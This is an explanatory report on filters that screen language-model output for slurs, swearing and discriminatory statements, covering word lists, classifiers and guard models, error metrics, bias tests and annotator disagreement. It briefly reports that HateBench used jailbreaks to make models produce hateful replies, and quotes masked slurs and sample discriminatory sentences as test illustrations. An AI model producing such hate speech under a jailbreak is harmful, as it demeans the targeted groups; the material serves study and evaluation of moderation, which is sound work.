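# Accuracy and Bias of Filters for Slurs, Swearing and Discriminatory Language in Language Model Output

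## What are these filters, and what counts as an error?

An output filter is a system, separate from the language model, that checks generated text and can block or flag it before the user sees it. Companies that offer chatbots, writing assistants and coding tools use these filters to catch slurs, swearing and discriminatory language, usually along with sexual content, threats and dangerous advice. Most models are already trained to avoid this kind of language, but companies add a filter because the training sometimes fails and some users try hard to make it fail.

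The filter also makes errors. It blocks some text that the company's policy allows and lets through some text that the policy prohibits. The policy is the written rules on which content the filter should block.

### One reply, from the model to the user

Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for the filters on its Gemini models, contains a worked example. A developer instructs Gemini 2.5 Flash to be as mean as possible, then asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter scores the model's reply in four categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each category gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for the probability that the text is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. The filter then sorts each score into a level from "negligible" to "high".

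In the example, the harassment probability is about 0.72 and the severity is about 0.31, and both are rated medium. The probabilities in the other categories are close to zero. Whether the filter blocks the reply depends on the threshold, which is the lowest rating it blocks. This developer has chosen the strictest setting, which blocks anything rated low or above, so the filter blocks the reply. The developer's program receives the scores and a code giving "safety" as the reason, but no text. If the developer had chosen to block only "high" ratings, the reply would have reached the user.

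The block looks like a mistake, because Google's policy defines harassment as "threatening, intimidating, bullying, or abusive comments targeting another individual", and the universe is not an individual. But the filter has erased the reply, so the developer cannot read it to check.

Google also shows results for the same request written in other programming languages. In one, the harassment score is 0.46 and the filter again blocks the reply. In another, the score is 0.0003 and the reply goes through. The scores probably differ because the model writes a new reply each time, and some replies are meaner than others. Because the filter scores each reply separately, trying a prompt once shows very little about how often the filter errs on replies to that prompt.

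Not every Gemini product runs this filter. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, Google leaves the adjustable categories off unless a developer switches them on.

### A block is not a refusal

If the model had answered that it would rather not insult the universe, the user would still have no list, but the cause would be a refusal rather than the filter. A refusal is text the model writes itself as a result of its training, and it goes through the filter like any other reply. Google's filters give the model no feedback when they block content, and they do not directly influence how it behaves.

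A developer can tell a refusal from a block because a refusal arrives as ordinary text and a block arrives empty. They can look identical to someone using a finished app, which may show the same apology for both. A third possibility is an input filter, which stops the user's request before the model writes anything. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) separates controls on the training data and controls inside the model from filters on its input and output. The paper covers image generators, but the same division holds for text. Filters are the quickest of these controls to change because changing them doesn't require retraining the generating model.

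Anyone measuring an output filter therefore has to exclude refusals and input blocks, or they will blame the filter for the model's caution. One tool that helps is Shieldstral, a small filter model that the French company Mistral released in August 2026. It can judge whether the assistant refused a request separately from whether the reply was harmful, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

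### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a word list. A program compares the reply with the list and acts on any match. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found one in GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. It held 1,170 words, and Copilot applied it both to what programmers typed and to what the model generated. GitHub had stored the words as hashes, codes that can't easily be turned back into words. NYU's *Banned* reports that the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" as well as offensive terms. Dolan-Gavitt described it as "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries seemed meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect anyone. Programmers have also complained, in a GitHub thread titled *Copilot stops working on gender*, that the assistant stops at code dealing with gender.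 One of them worked in fashion, where databases routinely include age and gender. They suspected banned words, but the cause remains unconfirmed.

A filter can mask a matched word instead of blocking the whole text. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the early language model GPT-2, replaced matches with asterisks unless the player turned the censorship off. Its list had 114 profane words, and *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) notes that "goddamned" was missing.

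To build a trained classifier, developers collect thousands of texts labelled acceptable or unacceptable and train a fairly small model to predict the label. The model can then score any new text. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion, and lists further scores for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier of this type is not given the policy itself. It infers the rule from what the labelled texts have in common, so developers have to retrain it when the rule changes.

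A guard model is a language model trained or instructed to judge whether a text breaks a content policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, built at Meta by further training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on examples from a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and replies. Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's reply. It answers "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it adds the codes of the categories the text violates. An operator can also use the probability the guard model gave to that one-word answer as a score.

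Other guard models make the score the main product. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, takes a text and a policy and weighs the answers "Yes" and "No" to whether the text violates the policy, as Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, describe. Shieldstral does much the same. If $z_{yes}$ and $z_{no}$ are the model's raw values for the two answers, the score is

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

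With raw values of 1.2 for yes and 0.3 for no, the score is 0.71. A threshold of 0.5 blocks that text, while a threshold of 0.8 lets it pass. Whoever runs the filter chooses the threshold and need not make it public. Chance and Chang point out that outsiders can see the categories of OpenAI's moderation service but not its decision boundary. On request, OpenAI supplies scores alongside a generated reply and leaves each application to use them to enforce its own policy.

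The last kind of filter is a general-purpose model that a developer instructs with a written policy, and it does the same job as a guard model without special training. Google's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* gives a sample policy that defines nine types of harm in a line each, and asks Gemini to return whether the text violates the policy and which type applies. This kind of filter may not produce a score, so borderline cases have to be decided without a threshold. Another of Google's samples, for checking inputs, does this with the sentence "If you are unsure, say safe." Changing the last word to "unsafe" would have roughly the same effect as lowering a threshold.

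These kinds of filter overlap. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to classify text, but the developer supplies the policy each time. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy of about 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and safe content, and borderline examples. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", which make wrong blocks more likely. Companies also run filters in sequence. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out texts that need a closer look, and sends only those to a slower model that reasons through the policy.

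### The end of Perspective API

Perspective's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw accepted requests for access until February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this sort has fallen.

Inan and colleagues objected to using such tools on chatbots in 2023, before the announcement. They wrote that the available moderation services, including Perspective, did not distinguish a user's message from an AI's reply, enforced one fixed policy, did not let customers retrain them, and ran on small models. Chance and Chang now describe a broad move to systems built on large language models, and name Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, OpenAI's omni-moderation and AllenAI's WildGuard among the likely successors.

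The newer kind of filter is not always better. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning through a policy takes more time and computing power. The closure also harms research, because Perspective had become the usual measure of toxicity and nobody will be able to rerun the old measurements on the live service after December.

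### Swearing, slurs and discriminatory statements

Swearing, slurs and discriminatory statements can each occur without the others, though people often ask for a filter against "offensive language" as if it were one thing. Swearing is obscene or vulgar language. A slur is a word that demeans members of a group. A discriminatory statement demeans people for belonging to a group or argues for treating them worse.

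Discourse, a maker of forum software, gives "I f*****g love you man" as an example of a post that Perspective's standard toxicity model would flag at the default thresholds but its "severe toxicity" model would not. The post contains swearing but no slur or discriminatory claim. "Landlords are right to turn away immigrants" is discriminatory but contains no word that a blocklist could catch. A history essay quoting a segregation-era sign may contain a slur without endorsing it.

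Policies categorize this content differently. Google's sample policy has separate entries for profanity, hate, harassment and "toxic" text. The first Llama Guard put slurs, calls for discrimination, hateful sentiments and violence in a single category. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a 2025 version whose hate category covers replies that "demean or dehumanize people" over characteristics such as race, disability or caste. The definition does not mention slurs, and none of the 14 categories is for profanity. Llama Guard 4 is therefore working as designed when it passes a reply full of swearing, and a company that promises its customers a chatbot that never swears needs another filter to catch such replies.

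### Wrong blocks and misses

A wrong block, or false positive, is acceptable text that the filter blocks or flags. If the policy allows swearing, blocking "this soup is f***ing delicious" is a wrong block. A miss, or false negative, is text that breaks the policy but gets through the filter, as when a word list passes the sentence about landlords. Lowering a filter's threshold produces more wrong blocks and fewer misses.

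Filters are especially likely to wrongly block language that superficially resembles abuse or often appears near abuse in classifiers' training data.

African American English (called AAVE or AAL in some studies) is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, spoken by many Black Americans. In "he be working late", the "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means that he usually works late. A chatbot may write this way because its user does, or because a character in a story does.

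An identity term is a neutral word naming a group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black". *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro et al., 2025) cites earlier work showing that filters often flag statements like "I'm gay" because identity terms are so common in hostile text online.

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use to express pride, solidarity or affection, as in "Happy Pride to all my fellow f*****s". Counter-speech quotes or mentions hateful language to oppose it, as in "He called her a k*** on the train, and nobody said a word. Shame on all of us."

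Whether blocking a reclaimed slur is an error depends on the filter's policy, and policies can be unclear. Chance and Chang compare two. Llama Guard 3's policy prohibits text that demeans or dehumanizes people. They argue that reclaimed use within a group does neither, so a faithful reading of the policy would allow it. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. Both clauses could plainly apply to a reclaimed racial slur, and they could also apply to the Pride greeting if "racial slurs" means slurs in general. Even when a policy is clear, readers disagree about particular texts.

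Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge in generated text, because whether a slur is reclaimed depends partly on who is speaking, and a language model belongs to no group. The model may also be writing dialogue or drafting a message for someone who does belong to the group. Chance and Chang used judgments from annotators who labelled social media posts, and the question told them to suppose that the author was a member of the group. A filter that receives only the model's reply has no such instruction and cannot check whether the speaker is a member.

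### Who bears each error

When a filter wrongly blocks text, it first affects the person who requested it, such as a novelist writing a scene in which a gay character comes out, or a student who wants a summary of a civil rights speech. Proebsting and colleagues ask whose stories generative AI will allow people to tell. The people affected may not know that a filter blocked the text, because a blank reply looks like a technical fault.

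When a filter misses offensive text, it harms whoever reads the text, especially readers from the group under attack. It also harms the company's public image. Dolan-Gavitt suggested that one motive for Copilot's list was the fear of becoming "the subject of the next viral thread about AI gone awry." Blank replies seldom go viral, so companies have a reason to prefer wrong blocks to misses, regardless of which error harms users more.

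Some researchers defend the same preference on safety grounds. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 guard models, says that missing harmful content is riskier than blocking harmless content. Its test set groups profanity with violence, threats and suicide. The argument is strong for threats and suicide, but it is hard to see how it applies to harmless swearing, such as in a love letter.

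Slurs are the difficult case because both kinds of error can harm the same people. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that hate speech a filter misses may drive marginalized users off a platform, and that filters also wrongly block speech by and about those users. With a stricter threshold, these users see fewer insults but have more of their own speech blocked.

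## How is a filter tested?

Researchers test a filter by running it on texts that already have correct labels and counting its errors. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the texts, because the same filter can look excellent on one collection and nearly useless on another.

### Counting the errors

Let $TP$ be the number of policy-breaking texts that the filter blocks and $FN$ the number it lets through. Let $FP$ be the number of acceptable texts that it blocks and $TN$ the number it lets through. Then

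$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{FN+TP} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that the filter blocks, while precision is the share of blocked texts that are actually unacceptable, so a filter can do well on one and badly on the other. Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, or F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

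A single score can hide whether a filter more often flags harmless text or misses harmful text. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models as filters on seven test sets of prompts, dialogue and short statements. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 mini had almost the same accuracy, 83% and 85%. But Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 mini wrongly flagged 6% and missed 25%.

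Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000,000 outputs and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, break the policy. A filter catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It therefore blocks 900 outputs correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so its precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%.

Now give the same filter a balanced test set, with 1,000 policy-breaking texts and 1,000 acceptable ones. It makes 900 right blocks and 10 wrong ones, and its precision is 99%. Its F1 is 0.94 on the test set and 0.15 on the traffic. If $\pi$ is the share of texts that break the policy, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

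$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

| Share of texts that break the policy | Right blocks per million texts | Wrong blocks per million texts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 7% | 63,000 | 9,300 | 87% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Balancing a test set is still useful because, as Hu points out, a model that flags everything would score well on a test made only of harmful texts. A balanced set also supplies enough texts of both kinds to estimate the false-positive rate and the miss rate. But precision and F1 measured on such a set don't predict what they would be on live traffic. For half of the chatbot's blocks to be right, the filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. On the balanced set, that improvement would reduce the wrong blocks from ten to one, which is easy to overlook.

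### Labelled collections

Filters are most often tested on large collections of texts that people have labelled as acceptable or not. Few of these collections consist of model output, but *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does. The researchers wrote three negative prompts and three positive or neutral ones, filled in each of 34 identity groups, and sent every resulting prompt three times to each of six language models. They repeated this with two jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and collected 11,016 replies in total. Two people labelled each reply, and a third settled disagreements. After the researchers discarded 3,178 replies in which the model declined to answer, 7,838 remained, of which 3,641 were hateful.

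A collection like this gives error rates for one kind of text and allows a fair comparison between filters. It doesn't show how well a filter works in ordinary use, because about nine in ten of the hateful replies came from jailbroken models and every prompt asked about an identity group.

The measured error rates also depend on how accurate the labels are. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the labellers was 0.96 on GPT-4's replies but only 0.61 on those of OPT, an older model from Meta. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study with nine models and 16,524 replies. These were too many to label by hand, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judge. On the original replies, its labels differed from the human ones 13.6% of the time, usually because it labelled a harmless reply hateful. Any mistake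 that a filter shares with the judge is counted as correct. OpenAI's own moderation service scored best on the new replies, and Becker and colleagues think this is likely because OpenAI made both the judge and the filter.

In their study, GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful replies, even with the jailbreaks, so there was no way to calculate a filter's miss rate on these models' output.

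Some researchers use existing labels instead of labelling text by hand. Proebsting and colleagues collected plot summaries of films and television episodes and used the age ratings as labels, assuming that a filter should pass the summary of any film rated PG-13 or below. The summary of an R-rated film may also be harmless, so this method can identify text that a filter wrongly blocks but not text that it wrongly passes.

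Others keep only the texts that everyone agrees on. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, did this for the overall tests on two of its four collections. This gives a cleaner answer key but removes the borderline texts, where filters probably err most.

Setting aside part of the training collection for testing creates a further problem, because both parts have the same quirks. Hartmann and colleagues cite a well-known set of tweets in which one person wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier could do well on that set by learning that person's writing habits.

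### Functional tests

To address this weakness, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed *HateCheck*, a functional test, which is a set of short cases each written to check one specific ability. They began with 59 candidate abilities, taken from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems punish people for quoting abuse to criticize it. The researchers kept 29 abilities for which they could write cases with a clear right answer. They left out humor because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful.

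Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful texts, such as threats, slurs and insults with altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble the hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from "I hate immigrants", and there are separate tests for harmless and hateful swearing. A filter that reacts to words alone will misclassify one side of such a contrast.

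Most of the cases come from templates. The researchers wrote sentences with a gap and filled the gap with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. This tests the filter on the same sentences about each group. The 460 templates produced 3,495 cases, and the researchers wrote another 406 individually. Five trained annotators checked every case. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers dropped those and all other cases from the same templates, 173 in total, which left 3,728.

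The results show where a filter fails, which an overall score can't. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), for example, Llama 3 misjudged about 94% of the HateCheck cases that quote hate speech to denounce it, but only 8% of neutral statements that name a group.

The overall HateCheck score is much less useful. Hateful cases make up 69% of the set, so a filter that blocks everything is right 69% of the time, more often than three of the four systems that Röttger and colleagues tested.

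Failing a test reveals a weakness in the filter, but passing it shows only that the weakness did not appear on those sentences. Röttger and colleagues call this "negative predictive power" and recommend using HateCheck alongside real texts. HateCheck's cases average nine words, have no surrounding conversation, and stay fixed while slang changes. A good result also means very little if the developer trained the filter on the published cases.

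*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extends the English tests to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 cases. Native speakers adapted the English cases rather than translating them, because idioms and slurs rarely have exact equivalents. The templates also needed more detail because in German, for example, the word for a group changes with gender, number and grammatical case. Arabic and Mandarin have their own spelling tests, including one for Arabic written in Latin letters.

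The test cases differ between languages, so a filter's score in Polish is not strictly comparable with its score in Hindi. The set covers only one variety of each language, such as Egyptian Arabic or Argentinian Spanish, and it has no tests for reclaimed slurs, because most of the ten languages lack direct equivalents of the English ones. The abilities it tests still come largely from the original interviews in Britain, the United States and Germany. For *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which extends the design to Southeast Asia, two local experts per country consulted national law before suggesting which groups to include.

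### Matched pairs and two measures of bias

HateCheck's contrasts change the meaning of a sentence but keep most of its words, so a good filter should produce different results for the two versions. Results should stay the same for a matched pair, where one feature changes, such as the group named, but the meaning does not.

Hartmann and colleagues built such pairs by swapping identity terms. They took a sentence naming a marginalized group, replaced the term with one for the corresponding dominant group, and compared the filter's scores. If $s$ is the score, $x_k$ the version naming the dominant group and $x'_k$ the version naming the marginalized one, the average difference over $n$ pairs is

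$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[s(x_k) - s(x'_k)\right]$$

A negative $D$ means that the filter gives higher scores to sentences about the marginalized group. Suppose it gives "My neighbor is straight" 0.15 and "My neighbor is gay" 0.35, a difference of −0.20. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter blocks only the sentence about the gay neighbor, but at 0.5 it blocks neither. The difference in scores therefore shows a bias but not how many people it affects. Counting the pairs in which the filter blocks only one version would show that.

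The main advantage of matched pairs is that they need no labels, because the filter only has to give both sentences the same answer. But the swap must not otherwise change the meaning. "The Jewish bakery closes on Saturdays" makes less sense with "Christian" in it. Hartmann and colleagues reduced this problem by using mostly short, explicit sentences, with 25,738 pairs from templates and 9,190 from real posts. They also calculated the differences separately for hateful and harmless sentences, because a swap is less likely to change the meaning of a harmless sentence.

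Dialect is harder to swap than an identity term. Turning "He usually works late" into "He be working late" means rewriting the sentence, which can change the tone as well as the grammar. A speaker of African American English has to confirm that the two versions match.

Matched pairs also can't show whether a filter is any good. One that blocks nothing treats every pair equally.

The other common measure of bias uses labelled texts. Proebsting and colleagues divide the false-positive rate for texts about a group by the rate for the whole collection:

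$$\text{ratio for group } i = \frac{FPR_i}{FPR}$$

If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable texts about disabled people and 2% of all acceptable texts, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio shows gaps between small numbers more clearly than a difference does, and it allows comparison between filters that block at different overall rates. The difference between 0.1% and 0.4% looks tiny, but the ratio is 4. Rates of 10% and 40% also give a ratio of 4 but mean a hundred times as many blocked texts, so the ratio should always appear with the rates themselves.

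Bias against a group can be measured by dividing the filter's rate of wrongly blocking acceptable texts about that group by its rate for all acceptable texts. The overall rate includes the texts about the group, which limits how high the ratio can go. If they make up half of the acceptable texts, the ratio can't exceed 2, even when every wrongly blocked text is about that group. Comparing groups by this ratio is also fair only if the texts about each group are equally hard to judge. If the texts about one group include more borderline cases, the filter will look biased against that group even if it isn't.

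*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five systems in eleven languages and found that a test that counts only wrong blocks can make the language a system handles worst appear the most fairly treated. A filter that recognises almost nothing in a language may block almost nothing in it, including abuse, and so make few wrong blocks.

### Thresholds, ranking and calibration

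If a filter produces scores, each error rate described so far applies to only one threshold. For example, a test might contain three texts that break the policy, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three acceptable texts, with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.8 blocks no acceptable texts but misses two violations. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three violations but wrongly blocks the text that scored 0.7. No threshold avoids both errors, because that acceptable text scores higher than two of the violations.

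The ROC curve shows all the options at once by plotting the share of violations caught against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, or AUC, is the probability that a random policy-breaking text scores higher than a random acceptable one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{breaking}} > s_{\text{acceptable}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{breaking}} = s_{\text{acceptable}})$$

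The six texts form nine pairs of one policy-breaking text and one acceptable text. The policy-breaking text scores higher in seven of them, so the AUC is 0.78. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common violations are.

AUC helps show whether a filter misses hateful statements because it ranks them poorly or because its threshold is badly chosen. On ToxiGen, a collection that includes machine-written statements about groups, Hartmann and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.83 for Perspective API, yet the filter missed 75% of the hateful statements. Perspective API ranked the statements fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones.

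But AUC also counts thresholds that no company would use. One alternative is to fix the false-positive rate and compare how much harmful text each filter catches. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) did this in *Iris Content Guard*, which introduces a classifier from the company Reflection. They allowed each filter to flag at most 5% of safe texts, with separate thresholds for user requests and model responses. On requests, Iris and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost the same F1 at their default settings, but at the 5% limit Iris caught 79% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 47%. Reasoning models like DeepSeek tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold.

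Even a 5% limit is loose for a filter that blocks text automatically. In the chatbot example, it would allow nearly 50,000 wrong blocks per million outputs. Iris is meant to select logged conversations for human review, where a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't affect the user.

The choice of threshold can also change the findings about bias, because a threshold that works best on average can work poorly for a particular group. Becker and colleagues set each filter's threshold to maximize F1, and almost every filter then wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. They attribute the problem to these thresholds because it did not appear in the original study's results.

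Calibration concerns whether a score means what it appears to mean. If a filter is well calibrated, about 80% of the texts that it scores at 0.8 break the policy. To measure calibration, researchers sort a filter's decisions into bins by how confident it was and compare that confidence with how often it was right:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|a_b - c_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of decisions in bin $b$, $N$ the total, $a_b$ the share that were correct and $c_b$ the average confidence.

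Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. A standard repair, temperature scaling, converts each score to log-odds, divides by a fixed number $T$ and converts back:

$$s' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With $T = 2$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. This rescaling cut the calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of its former size, but it changed no decisions because every score stays on the same side of 0.5. The order of the texts doesn't change either. A fairly well calibrated filter can still miss many harmful texts. The model with the lowest calibration error in Hu's main ranking missed 54% of them.

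A filter calibrated on a balanced test set, where half the texts break the policy, will be miscalibrated on traffic where violations are rare. On the test set, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the text breaks the policy. If only 0.1% of real outputs break it, and the texts are otherwise similar to those in the test set, the same score means a chance of just under 1%. Reading the score as 90% certainty would therefore greatly overestimate how many blocked outputs break the policy.

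### Samples of real traffic

The direct way to measure a filter's precision in use is to label a random sample of outputs from the live product. But violations may be very rare. In the chatbot example, a sample of 10,000 outputs would contain about ten violations.

Reviewing only what the filter blocked takes much less work, and a few hundred blocked outputs give a reasonable estimate of precision. Missed violations take much longer to find. The chatbot's filter lets through 989,110 outputs, of which 100 break the policy, so a reviewer would read nearly 10,000 on average to find one. Reviewers can sample more of the outputs that score just below the threshold and weight the results to match the whole traffic. They still need to include some outputs with very low scores, or they will never find the violations that the filter doesn't recognize at all.

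In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) show how such a shortcut can affect a test. They sampled messages that people sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in 2023, and about 7% were toxic. They used Perspective to screen most of the messages and counted any that scored below about 0.04 as harmless without reading them. This cut the labelling by around 60%, and a trial suggested it would miss only one in 48 toxic messages.

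That is a small loss, but they then tested filters only on the messages that people had labelled. This set lacked the easiest harmless messages, so its false-positive rates are probably higher than those in the full traffic. It also lacked any toxic messages that Perspective scored very low, which makes Perspective and similar filters appear to miss fewer toxic messages than they do.

A sample also represents only the product and period it came from. Ovalle and colleagues therefore advise companies to set thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations instead of relying on the published results.

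### From posts and prompts to model output

ToxicChat consists of user prompts, while most older collections consist of online posts. Both differ from what a chatbot writes. Posts usually state an opinion, while prompts ask a question or give an instruction, so an abusive request can look polite. Lin and colleagues trained versions of the same small model on ToxicChat and on several older collections. The version trained on ToxicChat did best on new prompts, even though some of the older collections were ten times as large.

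A filter's accuracy can also depend on whether it reads a text as a prompt or a reply, even when the words are identical. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) gave four guard models the same cases to check against a rule, once as a user's message and once as an assistant's reply. WildGuard's average AUC was 0.32 higher for replies, and on one test set it did barely better than guessing for messages. These tests did not cover hateful language, but they show that a filter's accuracy on prompts can differ greatly from its accuracy on model output.

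A filter's accuracy on human posts can overstate or understate its accuracy on model output. Shen and colleagues measured an F1 for Perspective of 0.68 on human posts, 0.89 on replies from Vicuna and 0.62 on replies from GPT-4. The difference between groups also reversed: Perspective did better on texts about gay, lesbian and bisexual people than on texts about straight people when the texts were human posts, but worse when they were model output. An auditor who tested only posts would have been wrong about which group the filter served badly.

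Length may explain part of the gap. The replies in HateBench averaged 66 words, over seven times the length of a HateCheck case, and a chatbot asked for a story may write far more. A villain's insult that would fill nearly all of a nine-word test case is a small part of a long story.

A filter's accuracy also depends on vocabulary, which varies from model to model. In HateBench, GPT-3.5 swore in 17% of its harmless replies and GPT-4 in 53%. Perspective's accuracy on harmless replies fell from 82% with GPT-3.5 to 46% with GPT-4. Replacing a chatbot's model can therefore change its filter's error rates even if the filter stays the same.

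## Who decides whether a block was wrong?

Every error rate depends on labels, which in the tests described so far came from researchers, trained annotators, film age ratings and another language model. Large collections of labelled text often rely on paid online workers, with only a few people reading each text. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Annotators with Attitudes* that most earlier work averaged those few answers and treated the result as the one correct label.

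When labellers disagree, a filter's error rate depends on how the tester settles the disagreement. Suppose six people judge a Pride greeting that contains a reclaimed slur, and two want it blocked. A filter that blocks the greeting is wrong if the majority decides, but right if one objection is enough.

### How far people agree

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among labellers. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80, but hate speech labels often score well below that. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports 0.46 on a similar measure for a collection called HateXplain.

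Agreement on reclaimed slurs is even lower. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the communities concerned to label 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the anti-gay f-word, the b-word for women and the n-word. The annotators answered seven questions about each post, including whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, and whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech. They answered the last question twice, once assuming that the post's author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming that the author did not.

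| Slur | Annotators | Alpha, all questions | Answers in favor of reporting, author in the group | Answers in favor of reporting, author outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 6 | 0.15 | 29% | 56% |
| b-word | 9 | 0.21 | 41% | 56% |
| n-word | 6 | 0.06 | 24% | 54% |

One passage in the paper swaps the annotator counts for the f-word and the b-word. The counts above match the published answers: the b-word has 900 answers per question, which is nine people each labelling 100 posts. The alphas appear to be averages over the seven questions.

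The 21 annotators were a very small and unusual group. The researchers recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work in AI. They gave the annotators definitions but no training, and asked them to answer from their own experience, not as representatives of a community. They also chose the posts partly because an automatic classifier had scored them as very toxic or not toxic. The figures therefore can't describe Black, LGBTQ or female social media users in general, but they do show that people in the same group, and even the same profession, can disagree.

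Annotators agreed most on whether a slur was derogatory, with alphas from 0.19 to 0.33. They found it much harder to agree on whether it was reclaimed. Even after the researchers merged two kinds of reclamation into one answer, alpha was about 0.10 for the f-word, 0.21 for the b-word and −0.03 for the n-word. Chance and Chang, who later tested filters on the same posts, needed an answer key, so they had to reduce these answers to "reclaimed" or "derogatory". For the n-word, that key is based on answers that agreed no better than chance. Neither label fits a post that uses the f-word as British slang for a cigarette.

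Some of the disagreement was about what a post meant. One tweet used the b-word for people who "want a lemonade moment so bad". One reader took it as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Other differences came from the annotators' own experiences, according to interviews with seven of them. The two who had labelled posts containing the b-word had first known it mainly as an insult to women and met reclaimed uses later, through college and social media. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they felt it belonged more to cisgender gay men. Both interviewees who had labelled posts containing the n-word thought that only Black people should use it, and one heard more malice in the "-er" form than in the "-a" form.

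One of the f-word interviewees wondered whether removing a post to protect one person was worth harming others who use the word, and concluded, "I don't know what a better world would be like."

### What annotators believe

An earlier study by Sap and colleagues measured how annotators' attitudes affect their ratings. In the first of two experiments, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts: five with swearing, five in African American English and five with anti-Black content. They also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

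People who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They also rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. Squaring these correlations shows that the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts and under 1% for the African American English posts. In this experiment, annotators' racist beliefs were much more strongly associated with misses than with wrong blocks of dialect.

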